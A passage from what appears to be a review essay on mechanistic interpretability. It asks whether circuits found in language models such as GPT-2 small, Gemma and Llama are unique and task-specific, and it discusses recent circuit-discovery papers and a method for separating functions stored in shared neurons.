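| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Three heads suffice in GPT-2 small, and two in each of the other models. The 2022 circuit has 26 heads, but the two counts measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked which heads can do the task when all the others are knocked out, whereas He and colleagues left every other head working and asked which ones carry to the last word the information about which name is repeated. Because the swap happened only at the last word, heads that act earlier in the sentence, such as the duplicate token heads, could not be candidates. The name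 movers still had to copy a name, but they didn't have to be in the set.

Changing what the three heads in GPT-2 small carry can switch the model's answer, but this doesn't mean the heads can do the whole task alone. They are three of the four S-inhibition heads described in 2022 as steering the name movers away from the repeated name. When they carry the donor's information, the name movers copy the other name. The small number of heads needed to switch the answer therefore supports the 2022 account.

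The counts depend on the 90% threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small exceed it by half a percentage point, and at a 95% threshold the smallest set in the pool has four heads. In the model with seed 21, the best pair fell just below 95% later in training and then rose above it again, so the circuit's size at that threshold went from two heads to three and back while accuracy barely changed. He and colleagues also show that researchers can easily misjudge such claims from samples. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, researchers relying on the best score would accept it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

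The best pair of heads is at 46.6% in GPT-2 small and at 90% or more in the other models, a gap too large for the choice of thresholds to explain. But GPT-2 small also had different training data, so the seed is not the only difference. The five models that differ only in their seeds look rather alike. In each, one head of the best pair is in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. The heads have different numbers within their layers, but those numbers are arbitrary labels. Further tests would be needed to show whether the corresponding heads do the same jobs.

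These results favour uniqueness in one respect. Of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads, exactly one is sufficient in each of the five models, and the smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small is the only sufficient set of its size in the pool. There seems to be one best answer to which heads carry the repeated name to the last word when the rest of the network is left intact.

### Circuits that do the same task with different connections

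But a network can contain several circuits that each reproduce its behaviour without the rest of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They also found that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

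"Exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, illustrates the problem. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same answers, so an experimenter has to check for the intermediate steps to tell which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation often passed even tests of this kind. But their networks were tiny, and a language task might rule out many more explanations because it has more possible inputs.

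Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits. They defined a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and set every other edge to zero. They used an optimiser to look for a small set of edges that still got the name right and whose removal made the model fail. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

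Chen and colleagues found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, that each chose the right name 100% of the time. Each used under 4% of the network's edges, and they shared only 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about double what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. It is still very small. They got similar results on a set of grammar tasks and one involving computer code.

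They conclude that several circuits, each able to support the task, are active during normal operation, rather than some being backups that activate only after damage. Their own removal test makes that hard to accept. With A removed, the network still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and everything outside both circuits, yet it gets the name right only 46% of the time, which is about chance. If B were a second, independent mechanism, the network should still have picked the right name without A. Either the 96 edges B shares with A are essential, or the remaining edges interfere with B once A is gone.

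In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times and found 11 edges that appeared in all 20 circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They stress how small that fraction is. But each circuit contained only about 3% of the network's edges, so if the searches had picked edges at random, almost certainly none would have appeared in all 20. Although the circuits differed in hundreds of edges, the 11 they shared were enough on their own to choose the right name more than 90% of the time.

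The amount of disagreement also depends on what researchers require a circuit to do. Chen and colleagues repeated the name task with two older search methods, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC goes through edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Its results change with the arbitrary order in which it goes through the heads of a layer. Edge Pruning finds a set of edges by optimisation, starting from random settings.

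| Search | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, removed edges carry activations from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, removed edges carry zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, circuit must match the network's probabilities for all tokens | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, circuit need only get the name right | 35 | 644 | 5% |

In both comparisons, the circuits agree much more when the test stays closer to the network's normal operation. A network with thousands of edges set to zero is far from its normal state, and may have many ways to get a name right. Requiring a match on the probabilities of all tokens rules out many of them. Even so, 29% agreement is far below what we would see if there were a single circuit.

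### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest subset of the 11 shared edges that would still work, and found a circuit of three edges. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and the third from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

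Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in the 2022 circuit, so in the intact network it lowers the right answer's score. It can still give the right answer on its own, and a plausible explanation starts with the second edge. That edge feeds only the part of the head that determines what it copies, and nothing reaches the parts that determine where it attends, so the head probably attends equally to every word. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of each name it attends to would lower John's more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

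If that is right, the circuit picks whichever name appears less often in the sentence. It gets the right answers without any name movers or S-inhibition heads, by a method that the full network may hardly use. A researcher could test this by adding a sentence about Mary at the beginning, so that both names appear twice. The three-edge circuit should then not clearly favor either name, while the full network might still output "Mary".

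So a circuit that can do a task in isolation may not be what the network relies on to do it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish being faithful to a network's behaviour from being faithful to the steps in between. The three-edge circuit is fairly faithful to the behaviour, but it can't be faithful to the steps, because almost all the activity in them is missing.

Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no component is indispensable. Cutting any one edge from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. We would expect this if the edges backed each other up. If they were three links in a single chain, cutting one should do as much damage as cutting two, so the chain alone can't explain the result.

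The three edges together also look hard to replace. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, their search found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only when they split the task in two by which name came first in the sentence. That split may be right, but it doesn't show that a circuit for the whole task can work without the three edges.

### Why so many subsets give the same answer

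Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that networks can have several circuits with little overlap. They treat a circuit as a set of contributions that add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 edges each add a whole number of points, from 1 to 100, to Mary's score. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges, but the total must lie between 10 and 1,000, so there are only 991 possible totals. On average, about 186 circuits must share each total.

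The real proof has the same structure, with more scores to match:

1. It assumes that keeping an edge adds a fixed amount to each of the network's output scores on each prompt, apart from a small error. The effect of a circuit is then the sum over its edges, which is why mathematicians would call this a subset-sum problem.
2. It rounds every score to a precision δ. If each circuit has s edges, no edge changes a score by more than B, and there are D scores to track, the rounded scores can form at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ patterns, where the brackets mean rounding up.
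3. If there are more circuits than patterns, at least two circuits must have the same pattern. If enough circuits share it, some two of them must also have few edges in common, because only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one.
4. If the right answer leads by more than twice the largest possible error, small differences in the scores can't change which answer wins.

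Therefore two circuits with few edges in common can give the same answers.

The counting argument is sound but a weak guide to GPT-2 small. The proof counts each head and each MLP block as one edge, giving 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. K can't be smaller than 2ᴰ, where D is the number of scores, so the proof no longer guarantees that two circuits coincide once D reaches 156. Scoring two names on 78 prompts is enough to reach that limit, though the finer edges in the experiments would raise it. Circuits might also coincide without the guarantee, because scores on similar prompts tend to be correlated.

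The counting also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. The proof has to assume separately that each circuit stays close to the full network. It also assumes that contributions still add up after nearly everything else is removed, which self-repair gives reason to doubt. The experiments are therefore the real evidence for non-uniqueness. The proof explains how non-uniqueness could arise even if the network doesn't have several mechanisms in any interesting sense.

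Yavuz's main experiment illustrates the point with real neurons. It follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from a large Qwen model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The riddle requires two steps, from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions like this and tested them on three small models. For each question a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then favoured the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

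Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

It would be a mistake to count two separate subsets that can each overturn the model's choice as two mechanisms, because the number of such subsets depends largely on how confident the model was to begin with. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, although larger groups had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' effects. Suppose the 12 neurons can together shift the scores by 10 points. If "Scar" leads by 4, two separate subsets worth 5 points each can both overturn that lead. If "Scar"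 leads by 6, no two separate subsets can both do so, since each would need more than half of the 10 points.

Yavuz found this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. He chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but simple addition predicts a trend in this direction. The groups also had much weaker effects on other questions, so each seems to contain material for one question rather than a general mechanism for taking the second step.

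### Different circuits, same computation

A researcher can test whether two circuits are different mechanisms by looking for inputs that one handles and the other doesn't. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C again, and should predict D. The researchers divided tokens into four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used ACDC to find separate circuits for each band and for a mixture. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

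The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had edges that the others lacked. But the edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between bands without harm. They call this apparent specialisation of the circuits "phantom specialization".

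Searches on the same band also gave different edges each time because of redundancy. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. A slight change in the prompts or the testing order can reverse which edge it keeps, even though the network hasn't changed. With 100 such pairs, two searches could produce circuits that share none of those edges.

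To check the tests behind this negative result, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied them to a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from memory when they saw another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of the models. With the same search and transfer tests, the researchers correctly found different circuits with different functions. The tests can therefore detect a difference, at least a large one. In the Pythia models, they might have missed an advantage of about one or two percentage points, and they would not have detected specialisation among the features within a head.

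The researchers also identified an error that could hide such results. Many studies find a set of edges but then test it by keeping every edge that leaves the selected components, including edges the search had rejected. In the Pythia models, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit can pass the test even when the edges the search selected are far from sufficient.

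### No single mechanism, or one with many descriptions?

One reading of these findings is that there is no fact about which mechanism a network uses. If 20 circuits can each pick the right name, nothing seems to make one of them the real one. Chen and colleagues lean this way. They accept that each circuit is meaningful, but think the task is done by many competing, partly redundant mechanisms spread through the network. Méloux and colleagues' toy networks support this reading, because a complete search still left several explanations that passed the usual tests.

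On the other reading, which Bayat Makou and colleagues favour for the copying task, one computation has many equivalent descriptions. A circuit leaves out most of what happens in a network, and there are many ways to leave things out and still get the right answer.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Suppose a motion needs six votes and receives nine. No particular six carried it, since many different sets of six would have been enough, but the record of everyone's votes still explains how it passed. Likewise, a researcher can record what every head and neuron contributed when GPT-2 small chose "Mary". Those contributions are facts about the network, even if no fact picks out one small set of edges as the mechanism.

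Chen and colleagues' own results also fit this reading. Their searches repeatedly found the same few edges, the results of those searches agreed more when the tests were stricter, and removing one of two circuits disabled the network even though most of the other remained. Each of these results would be unlikely if the network contained 20 separate ways to choose a name.

The second reading isn't proven for the name task, however. Some of Chen and colleagues' circuits spread their edges across the layers very differently, and two of them could compute the answer by different steps. The three-edge circuit probably differs from the 2022 one. Someone would have to run the circuits on unusual sentences, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with rare and common tokens, to see where they disagree. It would also help if a method that doesn't search for circuits, such as splitting up the weights, found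 the same heads.

If two descriptions are equivalent, having more than one is harmless in the way that Williams and colleagues' pluralism allows, and a researcher can use whichever suits her. But the network may still use an edge that a circuit leaves out. Nor does finding that the circuits for two tasks share few edges show that the tasks use separate mechanisms, since two circuits for the same task can share just as few.

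The existence of other circuits for the task doesn't settle whether the model's ability to do it can be removed. Chen and colleagues reduced GPT-2 small's choice of name to chance by cutting about 4% of its edges, even though the cut left other circuits for the task mostly intact. They scored each removal only by its effect on that task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the cut damaged the model's other language abilities.

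## Six tasks in five language models: does each have its own circuit?

To find out whether a circuit is specific to one task, a researcher also has to remove the circuits of other tasks and see whether performance on that task drops just as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison for six tasks in five models. They argue that, besides passing the usual tests, a circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that the task depends more on its own circuit than on the circuits of other tasks.

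### How the researchers found the circuits

Each prompt came with an altered version that had a different right answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | What the altered prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | The numbers |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)" | One term, so that the answer flips |
| Indirect object identification | Pick the right one of two names | Which person does the giving |
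| CopyColors | Answer a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer multiple-choice science exam questions | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same kind | The order of the options |

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B. All are small by 2026 standards.

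For 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani ranked the parts of each model by how much they affected the probability of the right answer. Patching each part separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated the effect with two methods. Both multiply the difference in a part's activation between the original prompt and an altered one by a gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in that activation. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) computes a single gradient using modified rules.

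They did all this for parts of two sizes. The coarse parts were whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model. The fine parts were single MLP neurons, 229,376 to 350,208 per model. In the main analysis, a prompt's circuit consisted of the top 10% of parts on that prompt, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts found in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

### Four measures

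Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, S is the task's circuit, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Accuracy is the share of 200 additional prompts that the model answers correctly.

- Reuse is the average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all prompts, or how much of a typical prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is (accuracy without a control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model. The control is a random set of parts from outside S, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. It allows for the fact that removing any large set of parts does some harm.
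- The specificity gap compares circuits. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the gap for A is D(A, A) minus the average of D(A, B) over all the other tasks B.
- The Jaccard index is the number of parts that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Two circuits of ten parts that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the addition circuit lowers a model's addition score by 70 points, removing the circuit for names lowers it by 30, and removing the circuit for science questions lowers it by 50. The specificity gap for addition is then 70 − (30 + 50)/2 = 30 points, so addition depends more on its own circuit than on the others. But removing the circuit for names would still damage the model's addition, so a positive gap is not enough to show that the two abilities are separable.

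### Coarse circuits recur, and fine ones are specific

| Circuits made of | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Coarse circuits are consistent but hardly specific. Removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are fairly specific but not very consistent. Over 95% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit are not in the task's circuit. The prompts' circuits still overlap more than they would by chance. If each were a random tenth of the network, almost no neurons would appear in half of them.

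Overlap between circuits explains much of the contrast. Coarse EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap. The two ARC tasks are an exception, since their neuron circuits have indices between 0.35 and 0.56.

This weakens the inference from shared parts to a shared algorithm. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo and colleagues found that the name task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But if addition and science questions also share most of their parts, two tasks may share parts only because every task needs them.

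Li and Subramani found 17 parts that all six tasks share in Llama 3.2 3B: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they have little effect. Another attends to the words each problem depends on: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean Logic and the names in the name task. So this second head seems to do a similar job for several tasks.

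### Circuits with nearly every MLP block

The gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence that tasks have no machinery of their own, because the EAP-IG circuits take in so much of each network. The published counts imply that the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks in both Llama models, 35 of Qwen's 36, and 23 or 24 of the 26 in each Gemma model. Removing it therefore removes nearly all the MLP blocks, and Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small couldn't pick names without its MLP blocks. If removing any of these circuits drives accuracy close to its minimum, the gap will be near zero whether or not the tasks also have separate parts.

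The control has a related problem. The addition circuit contains nearly all the MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from outside it can't include as many. The measured necessity of these circuits may therefore partly reflect a difference between MLP blocks and heads.

The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, no RelP circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, and the specificity gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, most of the RelP circuits contain more than half, and every gap is within 1.1 points of zero. Five models from three families are too few to establish the pattern, but the results suggest that some specificity appears even among whole heads and MLP blocks once a circuit leaves enough of the network running.

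Li and Subramani also removed only the parts of one task's circuit that another task's circuit lacked. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. The exception was addition, whose exclusive parts accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. These parts look like the separate machinery that the main comparison missed, but addition may also be easier to break, because a damaged model can still guess one of four options but has little chance of guessing a sum.

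The specificity of neuron circuits is harder to explain away. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for ARC Challenge has 173 neurons, under 0.1% of the total, and removing it lowers the model's accuracy on that task by more than half. The other tasks' circuits are about 15 times as large on average, yet removing one of them lowers ARC Challenge accuracy by only about 30%, so the larger loss can't be due to removing more neurons.

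The result also held when Li and Subramani set neurons to their averages over the altered prompts instead of to zero. The gaps for neuron circuits grew to 36.1 points with EAP-IG and 30.7 with RelP. Averages keep whatever is constant across a task, so this answers the objection from Yavuz's experiment that zeroing neurons may do damage only by removing a constant input.

This pattern did not hold for every task. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task left the models' accuracy on that task unchanged. Removing the Boolean Logic circuit at either level lowered accuracy only a little, but the models had answered just 57% to 88% of those two-choice questions correctly to begin with, so some were already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

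### When the method matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP are supposed to estimate the same thing, but their coarse circuits for the same task overlap less (Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks (0.56). The circuits therefore vary more with the method used than with the task studied.

If one method's circuits for two different tasks resemble each other more than two methods' circuits for the same task do, the circuits reflect the methods at least as much as the tasks. EAP-IG, for example, ranks MLP blocks highly on every task, and its circuits in the Gemma models are 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks.

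The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a network can contain several circuits that reproduce one behaviour. But both rank parts by estimated importance, and those estimates can be checked, because patching a given part on a given prompt has one true effect. A researcher could patch every head and MLP block directly on a sample of prompts and see which ranking is closer to the measured effects. Until someone does, the contents of any one of these circuits are weak evidence about how a model does the task. The evidence for the contrast between coarse and fine parts is stronger, because it appears with both methods.

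### One task label, several ways of doing it

Low reuse among neurons could mean that a model uses different methods for different examples of one task, or that it applies the same method to different content. For example, a model may use neurons that respond to Mary when it chooses "Mary" and other neurons when it chooses "John", even though it follows the same steps.

The name task probably involves the second. Li and Subramani tested it in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top 10% of features for each prompt reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

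Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for differences in method, and first showed that the usual search can't detect them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit for addition and one for entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. On their scale, a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than no circuit.

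| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit can do the other's task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does both. Of its connections, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% to the addition circuit alone and 55% to the entity-binding circuit alone. A researcher who didn't know the data mixed two tasks would see one faithful circuit and might describe it as one mechanism.

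These circuits are also more specific than Li and Subramani's coarse ones. Rai and colleagues kept only certain connections and tested whether they were enough for a task, whereas Li and Subramani removed whole parts of the model. The two results are compatible because two tasks can need the same MLP blocks but different connections between those blocks.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models, which gave 136 pairs. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither. One circuit for entity binding scored 0.93 when the prompt asked about the first of eight boxes and 0.27 when it asked about the last.

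Only the seven pairs are strong evidence of different methods. When a circuit transfers in one direction only, the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in their largest model. Circuits found on rarer words copied 92.1% of the more common words correctly, while circuits found on common words copied only 71.7% of the rarer ones, but further tests found no reliable sign of different computations. The totals also reflect entity binding more than tasks in general, since it supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

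As a remedy, they propose grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. This separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases, and in four of those the resulting circuits clearly divided the work. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

A head can also take part in several methods. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the name task one prompt at a time. For each word a head attended to, they split the output of earlier parts of the model into separate directions and found the few contributions that made the head attend there. They call these contributions signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into clusters that depended on the order of the names, and the same heads received systematically different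 signals in different clusters. When they gave models the task in four languages, the models reused heads across languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language.

A head may still do the same job in every cluster, such as copying the name it attends to, while different signals determine which name that is. The name task could then have one mechanism for its last step but several for the steps before it.

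Some heads do seem to be both consistent and specific. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give instructions with prompts that give examples, for tasks such as naming a country's capital. On average, 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these heads were specific to types of task. The study considers one kind of head, not everything a task depends on, so it doesn't contradict Li and Subramani. It suggests that searching for all the important parts can make it hard to notice a few distinctive ones among the many that every task needs.

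### Do these results count against separability?

The coarse circuits are evidence against treating whole heads and MLP blocks as the units of a mechanism. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two functions can both need it without using the same parts of it. Deleting every MLP block that a model uses for arithmetic would destroy most of its other abilities, but deleting only the parts that arithmetic needs might not.

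The neuron results are modest evidence for separability. Low reuse doesn't matter much for removal, because removing the few neurons that recur can be enough. In Gemma 2 2B, removing about 850 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, eliminated the model's ability to add. But removing another task's neurons also reduced accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks by between 26% and 31% on average. Much of that loss may come from removing the CopyColors circuit, which has almost 7,000 neurons. To judge whether addition is separable, a researcher would need to remove only the addition circuit and measure the effect on the model's other abilities, including those outside the six tasks.

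Human task labels also complicate the search for circuits. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have overlapping neurons, and the altered prompts change only the order of the options, so their circuits may have more to do with choosing a letter than with science. The name task may be one label for several methods. If a label doesn't match a single function inside the network, searching for its circuit will give confusing results even if the network's real functions are perfectly separable.

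Circuits made of better units might be both consistent and specific. Features are the obvious candidates because they can share neurons, but in a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found only a small improvement.

| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of the intact model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
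| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the gain in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits to do similar damage. A larger dictionary of features didn't raise reuse in the three tasks where this was tested.

This evidence comes from one model and one family of autoencoders. The autoencoders failed to reproduce some of the variation in the activations, from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one. Li and Subramani kept the unreproduced variation in place when they removed features, so any part of a function that it carried kept working.

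## Separate functions in shared neurons

Two functions can use exactly the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, a = 4 and b = 2, and stores them in two neurons:

- h₁ = (a + b)/√2 ≈ 4.24
- h₂ = (a − b)/√2 ≈ 1.41

Later parts of the network recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If a researcher sets h₁ to zero, a reads back as 1 and b as −1. If she sets h₂ to zero instead, both read back as 3. Each ablation corrupts both quantities, so she might conclude that the network has no separate way of storing a.

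But a has its own direction, along which both neurons increase equally. To remove a, she subtracts its contribution, 4/√2 ≈ 2.83, from each neuron. That leaves h₁ ≈ 1.41 and h₂ ≈ −1.41, so a reads back as 0 and b still reads back as 2.

Shared neurons therefore don't rule out separable functions. Ramsey and colleagues needed more than shared weights to show that propositional modularity fails. Experiments that remove whole neurons, such as those on neuron-level circuits, can miss this separation. Superposition relies on the same idea, but its directions are only nearly perpendicular.

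The example is an easy case because the network recovers a and b with simple sums. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, which can mix the two quantities again. A researcher has to remove one function and run the network to find out whether the other is unaffected.

### Reordering, rotating and tilting

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look for such directions in trained networks. They multiply a layer's activation vector, h, by a matrix Q to get a new vector, z = Qh. They divide the coordinates of z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. To remove function A, they set its block to zero and convert the result back into neuron activations with the inverse of Q.

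They allow three kinds of map, and each kind includes the one above it as a special case.

| Kind of map | What it can do | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Sort the neurons into groups | A and B depend on different neurons |
| Rotation | Turn the axes while keeping them perpendicular | A and B depend on perpendicular sets of directions |
| Invertible linear map | Tilt and stretch the axes too, within a limit | A and B depend on different directions, possibly at a slant |

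A rotation is enough for the opening example, but some codes need tilted axes, which are not perpendicular. Suppose the network stores h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, and recovers a as h₁ − h₂. If a = 4 and b = 2, the neurons hold 6 and 2. Zeroing h₁ changes only a, but zeroing h₂ removes b and also changes a from 4 to 6. No pair of perpendicular axes lets us remove each value without changing the other. The tilted coordinates z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂ do, because they equal a and b respectively.

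For networks that perform explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues find Q by training it together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B. They minimise

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg

where z_A and z_B are the two blocks, y_A and y_B are the right answers, and the last term keeps Q within the permitted kind. The loss is low when each block contains enough information to do its own task. It includes no penalty for information about B in A's block, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that removing a block will harm only one task.

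### The double-dissociation index

Saha and colleagues measure that separately, by removing each block at every time step and testing the network on new trials. They summarise the results in a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 from removing each task's own block. C₁ and C₂ are the drops from removing the other task's block. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

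One of their experiments used ten recurrent networks, each with 256 units that it updated repeatedly during a trial. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which of the two to report.

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

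The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so these averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This effect is bigger than it sounds, because the task has two possible answers and guessing would still get half of them right. Reducing one ability to guessing without affecting the other would therefore give an index of only about 0.37.

Only the tilted maps achieved this; reorderings and rotations gave indices near zero. The two abilities aren't fully independent, though. Removing the remainder (last row of the table) lowers performance on each task by about 15 points, so both rely on something outside their own blocks.

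### Tasks that share no neurons, and tasks that share everything

For their main test, Saha and colleagues used recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks and focused on two that have little in common. In Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it receives two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one.

Saha and colleagues compared two activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their inputs. Softplus always gives a positive output, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had found in 2019 that softplus networks develop clusters of specialised units and tanh networks don't. Saha and colleagues got a similar result by comparing how much each unit's activity varied across trials in each of the two tasks. By their criterion, 74% of units in the softplus networks were specialised, compared with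 30% in the tanh networks.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Index, tanh networks | Index, softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by specialisation | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Directions found by an invertible linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A more thorough search over groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So in the tanh networks, a researcher can disable one task and largely spare the other, but not by choosing which neurons to disable. Every method separates the tasks in the softplus networks.

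An answer counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the right direction, so random answers would be correct about 20% of the time. The intact networks scored above 95%. Reducing performance on each task to chance without affecting the other would therefore give an index of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The softplus networks come close to that value, and the tanh networks reach more than half of it.

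The softplus score is slightly lower for linear maps than for rotations, although every rotation is a linear map. The best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, so training must have failed to find the best linear map. A low score may likewise mean that the search missed an existing separation.

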